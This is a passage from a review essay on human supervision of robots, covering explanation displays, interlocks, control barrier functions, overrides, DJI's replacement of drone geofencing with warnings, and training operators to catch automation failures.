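The clearest result came from comparing the two versions of the analysis. Students who saw only the final scores took 19.9 seconds to make a correct decision, while those who also saw the working took 15.7 seconds, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. This was presumably because students who saw the working could check a score by looking for a missing symbol instead of redoing the sum. In the checking model, this kind of time saving makes a check worthwhile. Students who saw the working also reported less work, even though their screen was busier, which shows why counting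 the items on a screen is a poor way to predict workload.

### Letting operators choose how much to see

People may use an explanation better if they have asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let students decide for each mission whether to see the fuller screen. In the first experiment, 73 students did 150 missions with advice that was right 80 per cent of the time. When they had the choice, they asked for the fuller screen on 39 per cent of missions. Twelve students never asked for it, and four always did.

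Students asked for the fuller screen on missions they had already rated as harder, and the difference was large, at about one standard deviation. The stakes made no clear difference. The researchers had marked some missions as high-risk and cut the student's bonus more for mistakes on them, but students asked for the fuller screen on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones. Under the checking model, a larger penalty should justify more checking. Operators in the field may behave differently when lives, rather than a few dollars, are at stake.

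Letting the students choose between the basic and fuller screens didn't help them judge the advice. They accepted 91 per cent of correct advice when they could choose, 92 per cent when they always had the fuller screen and 88 per cent with the basic one. None of the three arrangements made them reliably better at rejecting wrong advice, and they reported a higher workload when they had to choose.

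This time, even the fuller screen did not raise sensitivity. Tatasciore and colleagues suspected this was because they had given students a preview of each mission and mixed the two screens at random, so they repeated the experiment with 88 new students and without either feature. The fuller screen now did somewhat better, but the overall difference in sensitivity was still not statistically significant, and choosing again did not improve accuracy. Choosing also no longer added to workload, possibly in part because students now rated their workload after every mission instead of once per block.

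The team then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones on the same task. On average, the fuller screen led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster, report a lower workload and trust the software more, but it did not lead them to reject more wrong advice. Pooling makes these results more precise, but all six experiments came from one group using nearly the same screens, so they provide little evidence about how other displays would perform.

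Transparency had worse results in a 2021 experiment from outside this set, by Bhaskara and others, which also used unmanned vehicles. Tatasciore and colleagues report that people who saw more of the reasoning rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong, so designers cannot assume that an explanation is harmless. Gegoff and colleagues note that some earlier studies explained the reasoning in long text or complicated graphics, while their own used simple symbols. Such differences might explain conflicting results, but only a direct comparison of the displays could show this.

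### From students to control stations

Most of the Australian participants were students aged about 20 who had learned the task that day. They had only that task to do, while a working operator may be watching several robots and answering a radio. In earlier experiments with the same task, the fuller screen did not make up for the effects of a second task or severe time pressure.

Short sessions may also understate what a good display can do. In the repeat experiment with 88 students, the two screens produced the same results in the first block of 50 missions. By the third block, the students with the fuller screen scored 0.6 standard deviations higher on sensitivity, apparently because they had needed practice to use the charts well. A session of two and a half hours is too short to show whether an operator who used such a display every day would gain more than these students did or learn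 to ignore it.

Fewer studies have tested professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret what an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings was showing them. Tatasciore and colleagues count this study among several with experts that generally favour transparency, but they also cite it when they advise caution where decisions are urgent. The 2022 review describes nuclear control room operators who rated their own awareness higher when the automation reported its activities in words and on screen. A study of crewed helicopters working with drones found a similar result using freeze-and-ask questions, which somewhat strengthens the evidence that transparency helps experts.

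Professionals also often have a different task from the students, who judged one recommendation at a time. A supervisor usually watches automation that is already acting and has to notice when to step in. The Tempe operator, for example, received no recommendation to accept or reject, so an experiment that prompts every decision cannot show whether a display would have drawn her attention back to the road.

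The greatest difference is how often the automation fails. Each student in the 2024 experiment saw 50 wrong recommendations in about two hours and learned after every mission whether the advice had been right. If one in 1,000 of a robot's plans were wrong, an operator would have to review 50,000 plans to see as many errors, and might never learn about the ones that did no damage. Researchers make errors common because they could not otherwise collect enough to analyse. Frequent errors also keep participants alert, much as practice with failures does in training.

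In another experiment by Gegoff's team, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the researchers told participants before each block how reliable the advice would be. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, the fuller explanation helped participants reject wrong advice when they knew that the advice was often wrong. When they knew that it was usually right, they accepted wrong advice more readily, and the explanation did not prevent this. Gegoff's team thought that participants may not have examined the explanation closely enough. A robot good enough to put into service will usually be right, so its operators may well accept a rare wrong plan even when the screen shows what is wrong with it.

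## Experiments and engineering on preventing wrong inputs

In the Western Australian experiments, students accepted about a quarter of the wrong recommendations whichever screen they used. Operators with good displays still give some wrong commands, often confidently, so designers also build safeguards into the controls.

### Seven methods, strongest first

The methods below are in order of how little each relies on the operator noticing the error.

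| Method | How it works | Robot example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the command | The station offers no way to give it | A pavement robot's station has no command to enter a road | Harm done with the commands that remain |
| Interlock | The command does nothing until stated conditions hold | A drone's engine-stop switch works only on the ground | A false sensor reading |
| Limit its size | The robot carries out a weaker version | A robot slows down as it nears a wall | Obstacles the sensors miss |
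| Separate and guard | The control is hard to operate by accident | The engine switch sits under a cover, away from the flaps | A deliberate action based on a wrong belief |
| Ask for confirmation | The station asks again before acting | "Stop the engine in flight?" | Habit, or a wrong belief |
| Warn | The station alerts the operator but obeys | The map turns red near an airport | Inattention, or disbelief |
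| Allow undo | The operator can reverse the command | The operator cancels a new route before the drone turns | Anything irreversible or noticed too late |

The first three can stop a mode error because they work even when the operator is sure the input is right. Guards mostly stop slips. Confirmations and warnings work only if the operator reads them and reconsiders.

This order ranks methods by how reliably they stop a command, not by how useful they are. An interlock also blocks a correct command if its designer has misjudged the situation, whereas a warning lets the operator proceed.

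### Removing and blocking commands

At Nogales, the designers could have removed the hazard by giving the camera its own iris control, so that the condition lever worked only the engine. They could also have made the second console start from the current settings when it took over, as controllers in many industrial plants do, and ignore each lever until the pilot moved it. No lever position could then stop the engine during a transfer. But the lever would still be in the shutdown position while the engine ran, and a pilot who later nudged it might stop the engine by accident.

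An interlock leaves the lever as it is and checks it first. The rule for a transfer is:

*Control passes only if every safety-critical lever on the new console matches the same lever on the old one.*

The NTSB lists four aircraft control levers on each Predator console: flaps, condition, throttle and speed. A throttle moves continuously, so the rule would need to allow a small difference there. For the condition lever, it gives these results:

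| Old console | New console | Result under the rule | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Middle | Refuse | Fuel valve closes and the engine stops (Nogales) |
| Forward | Back | Refuse | Propeller feathers |
| Forward | Forward | Allow, if the other levers match | Engine keeps running |
| Middle | Middle | Allow, if the other levers match | Engine stays off |

This rule would have blocked the Nogales pilot's first attempt at the transfer. He would have moved the lever forward, tried again and kept the engine running. The refusal message has to name the lever, because a hurried pilot who sees only "transfer refused" may conclude that the second console has frozen as well. The rule would also have caught the mismatched settings that made one drone jump its chocks on the ground.

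The rule has a weakness because pilots transfer control mostly when the old console has failed. If a frozen console cannot report its lever positions, a strict interlock would block the transfer and leave the drone under a console that no longer works. The designer could instead compare the new console's levers with the fuel valve, flap and power settings the aircraft last reported, provided the link still works.

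An interlock can also fail if its sensor does. An interlock that prevented engine cuts unless the aircraft was on the ground would have saved the Watchkeeper in Wales, which was 40 feet up. But the aircraft's landing system had just failed to sense a real touchdown. If the drone had in fact been sliding across the grass, an interlock that used the same sensor might have blocked a cut that the crew needed.

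### Letting through a weaker command

Most commands to a moving robot can vary in size, so the system can reduce a command instead of refusing it. The simplest way is a fixed speed limit, but a limit low enough for a corridor makes the robot needlessly slow in an open yard. A control barrier function sets a limit that depends on how close the robot is to danger.

It starts with a number that is positive while the robot is safe. For a robot facing a wall at distance *D*, with a margin of 0.5 metres, that number is *D* − 0.5. The next step limits how fast the number may shrink, in proportion to its size. At a rate of 1 per second, the speed towards the wall may not exceed

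1 × (*D* − 0.5) metres per second

Finally, software called a filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the operator gave. Here the operator keeps asking for 2 metres per second:

| Distance to wall | Highest permitted speed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3.5 m/s | 2 m/s, as commanded |
| 2 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m/s | Stops |

Even if the operator holds the stick fully forward, the robot slows as it approaches the margin and does not cross it. If the operator also commands 1 metre per second along the wall, the filter does not change that part of the command, because it brings the robot no closer to the wall.

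The filter depends on an accurate distance measurement. Suppose the sensor reads 0.8 metres too long. At a true distance of 1.2 metres it reports 2, so the filter allows 1.5 metres per second when it should allow 0.7. The robot slows down as it approaches but still hits the wall at 0.3 metres per second. An error smaller than the 0.5-metre margin would only use up part of the margin. If the sensor misses a glass wall, the filter sets no limit, and an operator who has come to rely on it may brake late. Underestimating the distance is safer but irritating, because a cloud of dust that looks like a wall half a metre away stops the robot.

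The filter also has to act on fresh readings, which is a reason to run it on the robot rather than at the control station. A signal may take 200 milliseconds to go out and back, and in that time a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 30 centimetres. The robot must also be able to brake as hard as the filter requires, which it may not manage on ice. In this example, the filter starts to slow the robot 2.5 metres from the wall, and the robot must then be able to decelerate at 2 metres per second squared.

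### Virtual fixtures and force feedback

A virtual fixture is a software guide that helps an operator move a remote robot, much as a ruler guides a pencil. Some fixtures steer the robot along a path, and others keep it out of a forbidden region. The operator may feel the fixture as a force in the control handle. Because the software creates that force at the operator's end, a slow connection to the robot doesn't have to delay it.

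Rosenberg (1993), in *Virtual fixtures as tools to enhance operator performance in telepresence environments*, tested combinations of touch and sound as guides for people putting a peg in a hole, a standard remote-handling task. The tests used Fitts's law, which relates the time needed to reach a target to its distance and size. According to VRARWiki's *Virtual fixture*, eight people took part, and the best result was a performance improvement of about 70 per cent. In a peg task, however, the software can be given the operator's exact target in advance.

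Keeping the robot out of a region can slow the task. In *Virtual Fixture Assistance for Suturing in Robot-Aided Pediatric Endoscopic Surgery* (2019), six volunteers looped a thread with two simulated surgical instruments. Without fixtures, the median time was 14.6 seconds. A fixture that kept the instrument shafts from colliding raised it to 17.1 seconds, and adding a second fixture for guidance along the path did not reduce it. With both fixtures, the path was free of collisions. The volunteers said they had more to do without the fixtures, because they had to watch for collisions themselves. For a surgeon, avoiding collisions is probably worth an extra two and a half seconds per loop, though the added time accumulates over a long operation.

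A guide can also help without applying any force. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Virtual Fixtures for Teleoperation of Hydraulic Construction Machine* (2023), five beginners used a remotely controlled machine to insert an 8-centimetre hammer into a 10-centimetre hole. When the screen showed them a suggested path, they tended to move several joints at once and took a more direct route. They also reported less mental demand and effort. However, this kind of fixture does not prevent wrong inputs, because the operator can ignore it.

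### Robots that correct the operator's commands

In shared control, software combines its own steering with the operator's, and the combined command can be wrong even when neither input was. If the operator steers left of a post and the software steers right of it, the average sends the robot into the post. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) therefore put a filter after the averaging to check the command the robot is about to carry out.

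Ten people used handheld controllers in virtual reality to steer a seven-joint robot arm. They had three minutes to move three cubes into a basket through clutter, and they failed if they exceeded the permitted number of collisions, dropped a cube outside the workspace or ran out of time. Guler and colleagues compared the filter with a penalty that discouraged the arm from going near obstacles and with no obstacle handling. Each participant tried all three conditions five times with shared steering and five times without it.

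About 80 per cent of attempts succeeded in most conditions. Shared steering without the filter tended to cause more collisions than no help at all. Adding the filter reduced collisions, but participants had the fewest when they used the filter and did all the steering themselves. With ten participants, Guler and colleagues treat these differences as trends and do not claim they are statistically reliable. Participants were split between preferring no help and preferring shared steering with the filter, which suggests that people dislike partly reliable help more than they dislike being corrected.

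Guler and colleagues also ran the arm without people, on a path through a shelf deliberately planned to clip the shelf's edges. The arm averaged 44 collisions with no avoidance, 19 with the penalty and 17 with the filter. With slowly moving obstacles, the averages were 13, 1.6 and 2.1 respectively, so the filter prevented no more collisions than the penalty, although its contacts were shorter and shallower. In theory, a control barrier function keeps the robot in the safe set permanently, but this filter worked in small steps and did not estimate how fast obstacles were moving. The filter also made the joints move more jerkily.

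*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a filter on a real humanoid robot. The filter allows for some uncertainty in the robot's behaviour. While remotely steering the robot to move paper cups across a table, a person sent its right hand towards an obstacle four times. Each time, the filter changed the movement and the hand did not touch the obstacle. These deliberate attempts show that the mechanism works, but they do not show how it would handle unplanned errors.

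Operators may work against a filter they do not understand. Guler and colleagues point to earlier work in which people agreed more with a shared controller, and liked it better, when they could feel or see what it was doing. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested this with 25 people who used a joystick to guide an arm that was guessing which object they wanted. They gave fewer corrections when the arm showed or announced its guess. Showing the odds for every object did not consistently help further. On a simple shelving task, 52 per cent preferred that fuller display, but only 16 per cent did on a cluttered sorting task, where 48 per cent preferred a single box around the most likely object. A filter could likewise mark the obstacle it is avoiding, so that operators can see why the robot is slowing down and do not respond by pushing harder.

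### Guards and confirmations

The wartime comparison with the C-47 supports keeping controls separate and distinctive. On a touchscreen, where every button feels alike, a designer can require an unusual movement instead. On many small drones, the pilot stops the motors by holding both sticks in a corner for a moment, which is hard to do by accident. This does not prevent a crew from stopping the motors deliberately because it wrongly thinks the drone has landed.

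A confirmation prompt also catches slips at first, but people learn to answer it without reading it, which psychologists call habituation. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary computer users. In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied a consent dialog for more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool and found that people agreed more often when it looked like a software licence, apparently because they had become used to accepting licence agreements over the years.

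In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps, some of which asked for risky permissions. People heeded the permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings looked different each time. Factors other than habit also matter. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million browser warnings and found that people clicked past 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33 per cent of Firefox's.

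Routine confirmation prompts are rarely useful, even though an operator who can crash an aircraft may well read them more carefully than someone installing a game. If an operator confirms 200 commands a day and one in 10,000 is wrong, the prompt is useful once every 50 working days and a nuisance the other 9,999 times. It makes more sense to save prompts for rare, irreversible commands. The prompt should also show a fact the operator may have wrong. The Watchkeeper crew might have looked again if asked "Stop the engine? Height 40 feet, climbing", but they would have answered yes to "Are you sure?"

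### Undo

Undo helps only if the operator notices the error in time to reverse it. The Coast Guard crew did when its engine stopped, but the Nogales pilot did not know what to undo. An error can also destroy the means of undoing it, as in Norman's text editor.

Undo suits supervisory control better than remote driving. A new waypoint may lie an hour ahead, so the station can show the changed route and let the operator cancel the change until the turn. For commands that take effect sooner, the station could hold each one for a few seconds before sending it. A three-second delay matters little on a long survey flight, but a car at 50 km/h travels more than 40 metres in that time.

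### DJI turns its no-fly zones into warnings

The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of small drones, has tried both a hard limit and a warning on a very large number of operators. In 2013 it introduced geofencing, which uses satellite positioning to keep drones out of mapped areas. According to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, a drone would not take off inside a no-fly zone, and one that reached the edge slowed down and hovered.

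On 13 January 2025 the company replaced these zones in the United States with what it calls enhanced warning zones. The app now shows the official map of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and alerts the operator, who decides whether to fly (DJI, 2025). The company had made the same change in several European countries in 2024.

One reason DJI gives is that operators who got instant approval from the FAA's automated system to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request by hand. Police and fire services faced the same delay. DJI's zones also followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's map, so some operators could not tell where they were allowed to fly. The company adds that regulators hold the operator responsible and had never required geofencing, and that it had seen no evidence of greater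 risk in Europe. DJI benefits from fewer customer complaints, and it published no figures.

The argument for keeping the limits is that they stopped operators who had not looked at the map, without demanding their attention. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* notes that removing the limits leaves a particular gap for drones under 250 grams, because their operators can also switch off Remote ID, the radio signal that identifies a drone to the authorities. Shortly before the change, a drone of that size damaged the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles.

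That collision happened while the old limits were still in place, so it is weaker evidence for hard limits than it seems. The FAA had temporarily closed the airspace over the fire, but Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes an explanation that a drone could enforce a new closure only if it had gone online before the flight to download it. This problem affects closures over wildfires, where a stray drone can do a lot of harm, but not permanent zones around airports.

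ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a university study for the FAA, predicts that the change will lead to more flights into protected airspace. Its data predate the change, so it could not measure the effect, but they do show how much the hard limits had let through. The researchers could not match 156 of 335 drone flights near Daytona Beach airport, or 255 of 376 near Terre Haute, to an approval from the FAA's automated system. Some of these operators may have had another kind of permission.

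Pilots' reports of drones near airports give a rough idea of what has happened since (Magill, 2026, *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*).

| Quarter | DJI's limits in the US | Reported sightings |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | Hard | 382 |
| April–June 2025 | Warnings | 617 |
| July–September 2025 | Warnings | 532 |
| October–December 2025 | Warnings | 304 |
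| January–March 2026 | Warnings | 320 |
| April–June 2026 | Warnings | 601 |

Sightings nearly doubled in 2026, mostly because of the season, since the same months of 2025 had slightly more. The last quarter of 2025 had fewer sightings than the last quarter of 2019, when the hard limits applied. So there is no sign of a surge, but there could easily have been a moderate rise that these numbers don't show. The figures for 2024, which would make the fairest comparison, are missing, and the number of drones and the rules have changed since 2019. Many sightings are also doubtful. In June 2026 an airline pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near New York, but an inspection found no damage.

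A hard limit does little to stop people who intend to break it. *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that DJI warned in October 2026 about a pirated copy of its app that lets drones take off in restricted zones and turns off Remote ID. Geofencing can prevent honest mistakes, but the sightings do not show which flights were accidental and which were deliberate.

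American lawmakers have proposed going back to hard limits. Senator Slotkin's amendment in the Congressional Record (2025) would require geofencing on all civil drones, with exceptions for flights the government authorises. A House amendment, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), would require it only on DJI drones. The FAA's *Restricting Drones Near Critical Infrastructure Sites* (2026) instead proposes letting operators of sensitive sites request drone restrictions overhead, and its *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule* describes enforcement through Remote ID, fines and criminal charges. Penalties may deter deliberate intruders, but they don't stop a pilot who has misread the map from entering restricted airspace.

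The hard limit seems the better design for preventing accidental flights near a major airport, because the boundary is fixed, few people need to cross it, and a collision could kill hundreds. DJI's strongest complaint was that permissions were slow, but it could have fixed this by accepting the FAA's approvals automatically.

### When the blocked command is the right one

Designers block inputs based on the situations they anticipate, but an emergency is often one that nobody anticipated. A drone with a failing battery may be able to reach only one empty field, inside a no-fly zone. If the drone stops at the boundary and hovers, it will come down on whatever is below. A crew whose drone is flying towards a town and ignoring every other command may need to cut the engine in the air, which an interlock against the Watchkeeper error would prevent. A robot that keeps half a metre from every obstacle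 cannot push through a half-open door to escape a fire.

Better sensors and longer lists of exceptions reduce the risk of blocking a necessary command but cannot remove it, because the operator may know something that the robot cannot sense. Even if such cases are rare, they matter because wrong commands are also rare, and blocking an emergency command may do more harm than an ordinary error. The trials of fixtures and filters did not measure this harm, because nobody needed to hit anything in the suturing and virtual-reality tasks.

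An override gives the operator a way past the block. Designs differ in who has to agree and how long it takes.

| Override | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permission in advance | Someone else reviews the request and unlocks the limit | Too slow for an emergency |
| Self-authorisation | A verified operator accepts responsibility and proceeds | Can become a routine click |
| Second person | Two people must act together | Useless when one is absent, as the instructor was at Nogales |
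| Extra force | The operator pushes through the resistance in the handle | A frightened operator may push hard by mistake |
| Press and hold | The limit lifts only while the operator holds a separate switch | Occupies a hand |
| Automatic release | The robot lifts the limit when it detects an emergency | Relies on the sensors that may be at fault |

DJI's manual review is an example of getting permission in advance, which works for a planned inspection but not for a search that starts in ten minutes.

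An override also lets some errors through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interlock blocks 100 attempts to cut an engine in flight, of which 95 are errors and 5 are necessary. Without an override, all 5 necessary cuts fail. With one, operators might force through 4 of the necessary cuts, but also 10 of the errors. The override then prevents 4 failed emergencies but allows 10 crashes, which is worthwhile only if a failed emergency is more than two and a half times as bad as a crash. The override is probably worthwhile over a town but may not be over empty desert.

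The details of an override's design can change those numbers considerably. An override should lift only one limit, so that a pilot who needs to land in a closed field keeps the protection against hitting a building. It should also end by itself, unlike the lengthened lost-link timer that one of Hobbs's pilots used to stop unwanted returns. Press and hold is the best of these for a limit that an operator may have to break within seconds, because it ends when the operator lets go and needs no one else's agreement. When there are minutes to spare, a second person is more likely to notice that the operator has misjudged the situation.

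The station should also record every override. If operators hold down the switch at the same doorway every morning, they are getting used to ignoring the limit there, and the engineers should move it.

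## Experiments on training operators

Interlocks and filters stop some wrong inputs, but an operator still has to notice when a robot has gone wrong and decide what to do. Training can target four abilities: working the controls, knowing what the automation does and where it fails, detecting failures, and taking over. An operator can have one of these abilities without the others. The Watchkeeper crew, for example, knew how to stop the engine but had never practised recognising an abandoned landing. The clearest experimental results are about detecting failures.

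### Hearing about failures and meeting them

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and named the fault. Students could check the aid against the tank levels and flow rates, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, so the researchers could count the checks.

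All the students first learned to find faults by hand. They then practised with the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid handled all ten practice faults correctly for half the students, but raised no alarm for two of the ten for the other half. The researchers gave this second group feedback so that nobody overlooked those failures.

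In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent failed to respond before a reading went far out of range, compared with 18 per cent of those who had also experienced failures during practice. While the aid was silent, the second group had checked 19 readings a minute and the first group 14.

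This does not show that warnings are useless, because everyone received one. The warning alone may have had little effect because it contradicted what the students had seen, which was the aid getting all 19 faults right before it first failed. When it missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well, with 22 and 18 per cent overlooking it. The students who had only been warned had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in practice. Including failures in simulator training lets operators learn this without anyone getting hurt.

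Such practice matters more when the automation is reliable, because an operator may otherwise work for months without seeing it fail.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested how 88 students responded to wrong diagnoses in a newer version of the simulation. All the students had again been warned. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session, and all received one at the end. The final diagnosis misled nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, but only two of the 44 who had. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times in between made no clear difference.

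| Earlier failure | Later failure | Misled after a warning only | Misled after a warning and an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fault (Bahner and colleagues) | Missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed fault (Bahner and colleagues) | Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |
| Wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | Wrong diagnosis | 20% | 5% |

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to real control stations than their size. Reichenbach and colleagues note that the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 20 to 75 per cent in earlier experiments with much the same task.

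### Practice with one kind of failure

Practising with missed alarms did not help students handle wrong diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, trainees practised with wrong diagnoses instead. They then checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to judge the alarm and the diagnosis separately, even when one device provides both. This is sensible, since one function can be reliable while the other isn't, but it means a course has to include failures of each.

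A later experiment tested 45 participants a week after training. They had trained for three and a half hours with automation that either worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them, and the test included both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned that the automation was right whenever it raised an alarm. If so, training with only one kind of failure could leave operators worse prepared for another.

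Training can also be too narrow within one kind of failure. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of drivers whose automated steering fails without an alert, warns that people may become highly practised at a few specific failures if researchers keep repeating them. An instructor could vary how sharply the car drifts, so that trainees don't just learn to make the same turn of the wheel at the same moment.

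### Checks that don't register

Of the 11 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end of Reichenbach's experiment, six had skipped some of the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. The other five had opened all of those readings, but four of them seem to have looked without properly taking the information in, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing".

A checklist that only requires operators to open each reading would not have helped those four. Trainees could also be required to say, before opening a reading, what it should be if the diagnosis is right. That might help, but none of these experiments tested it.

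The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both experts and novices check automation too little, and that simple practice does not fix this. It also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following wrong advice. The experiments are broadly consistent with these conclusions. Bahner's warned group did badly despite plenty of simple practice, all of it with an aid that worked. Experiencing failures during training greatly reduced errors but did not eliminate them, so operators with the best available training will still accept some wrong advice.

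### Too many failures, too early

Failures in training can also teach people to reject automation that works. In *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation* (2007), Freedy, De Visser and colleagues trained 12 young adults for 90 minutes to supervise a simulated armed ground robot. The participants then completed 15 missions each, with the robot's shooting good in five, middling in five and poor in five. They were supposed to take manual control only when they expected it to save time.

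Participants who used the poor robot first relied more on manual control with the better ones. Freedy and colleagues conclude that a bad start made people insensitive to later improvement. The evidence is weak because the 12 participants were spread over six different orders of using the robots, but it fits Lee and See's account of trust.

Bahner's trainees saw the system fail on two faults out of ten, which would be an alarming rate in service. Trainers who use a rate like that should tell trainees how often the real system fails and let them work with it when it is performing normally. Otherwise, the course may correct overreliance on the system but leave trainees relying on it too little.

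Some failures are also easier to learn than others. Freedy's participants completed missions faster as they got used to the poorly performing robot, apparently because they learned to move it closer to its targets. They hardly improved with the middling robot. Freedy and colleagues suggest that people adapt better to distinct behaviour. If so, failures with no recognisable pattern will be the hardest to teach.

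### Limitations or responsibilities

*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) compared three groups of drivers in a simulator. One group learned the automation's limitations, which manuals and courses often list, another learned what the driver remained responsible for, and the third had no training. Training on responsibilities improved drivers' behaviour, but training on limitations did not. Drivers improved more on the events that the training had covered.

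The result may be explained by the fact that a driver who has memorised a list of limitations still has to recognise each one on the road, whereas the duty to watch the road applies everywhere. DeGuzman (2023) interviewed people who had seen both kinds of training video and found that the limitations video may also have made newcomers less interested in using the systems at all. Every driver in the simulator had an attention monitor and sat in the vehicle they were supervising, so the simulator result may not apply to a remote operator who answers a robotaxi's queries from hundreds of miles away.

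Teaching people where automation fails can also mislead them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports an experiment in which people learned about a language model's typical errors and then predicted when it would fail. Their predictions became more accurate for questions in ten subjects but less accurate in four. Similarly, an operator who has learned that a robot struggles at kerbs might pay too little attention when it is on a ramp.

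### Experienced operators and gifted ones

An organisation could also try to hire experienced operators, who may need less training, but *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* (Pei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) offers only weak evidence that experience helps. Pei and colleagues tested 30 people in an armoured-vehicle simulator. Skilled operators scored higher than beginners, both when they rated their own awareness and when they answered questions during a pause, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pei and colleagues nonetheless conclude that experience improves situation awareness. They also classed participants as skilled if they had used the simulator five times, so the comparison provides little evidence about operators with years of service.

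Experience on a different machine can even do harm, as it may have at Nogales, where the pilot was used to an older drone.

According to *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), working memory and the ability to sustain attention are related to cognitive lock-up, in which an operator focuses on a first failure and neglects later ones. For instance, an operator absorbed in a frozen console might not notice that the engine has stopped. Employers could test applicants for these abilities, but a correlation in an experiment doesn't show that such tests would prevent accidents. Practising with two failures at once seems at least as promising, and it doesn't exclude any applicants.

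### Simulators and fading skills

An instructor can't safely stop a real drone's engine over a town, so most training for failures has to take place in a simulator. *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems* (Tyler, Adavikottu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on drones, mining, forestry and surgery and finds strong support for realistic simulators. It reports that in mining and excavation, people trained in virtual reality handled hazardous terrain and automated machinery better than people trained by traditional methods.

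They are mainly interested in adding brain stimulation to such training. They cite a US Air Force experiment in which half an hour of weak current through the scalp improved trainees' visual search by 25 per cent. Finding targets in an image is a small part of supervising a robot, and a trainee who finds them faster could still accept a wrong diagnosis.

A simulator can prepare people only for the failures it includes. The Watchkeeper simulator could not produce the combination of events that misled the crew in Wales, and adding more single failures would not have fixed this.

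Skills also fade when the automation does the work. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 56 students different amounts of help with the life-support task. One aid named the fault, another also listed the repairs for the student to carry out, and a third made the repairs itself once the student agreed. Only the third aid caused problems when students had to return to manual work. Carrying out the steps, even on a machine's advice, may be enough to preserve the skill for a while.

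Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz's team, which found the opposite. People with the most automated aid coped better after it failed completely, apparently because they had used the time it saved to cross-check its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that time pressure differed between the groups and that practice affected the results. What operators do with their spare time may matter as much as how much the machine does for them.

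Neither experiment shows how often operators need refresher training, because the longest gap between training and testing in any of these experiments was one week, and an operator may go months without a takeover. A company that runs a fleet could find a suitable interval by testing half its operators after one month and the other half after three, using the same simulated failures.

### Training as a substitute for a better control station

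Manufacturers and employers sometimes treat training as the solution to a confusing control. A proper test of that idea needs four groups, using either the old station or a redesigned one and receiving either basic or thorough training. Such experiments are hard to find. None of the training experiments above also varied the display, and the transparency experiments gave all participants much the same training.

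In a hypothetical experiment, operators using the old station might make 20 errors per 100 transfers of control after basic training and 5 after thorough training. On the redesigned station, they might make 2 after basic training and 1 after thorough training. Thorough training would then close most of the gap between the stations, but thoroughly trained operators on the old station would still make more errors than operators with basic training on the new one. In a retest six months later, errors on the old station might have risen to 12 while errors on the new one stayed at 2, because the benefit of a redesign doesn't depend on what operators remember.

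Indirect evidence suggests that training alone would not be enough to prevent input errors. An FAA working group found that pilots across age groups and cultures still made errors when programming their flight computers despite their training, although the group thought that training could be better.

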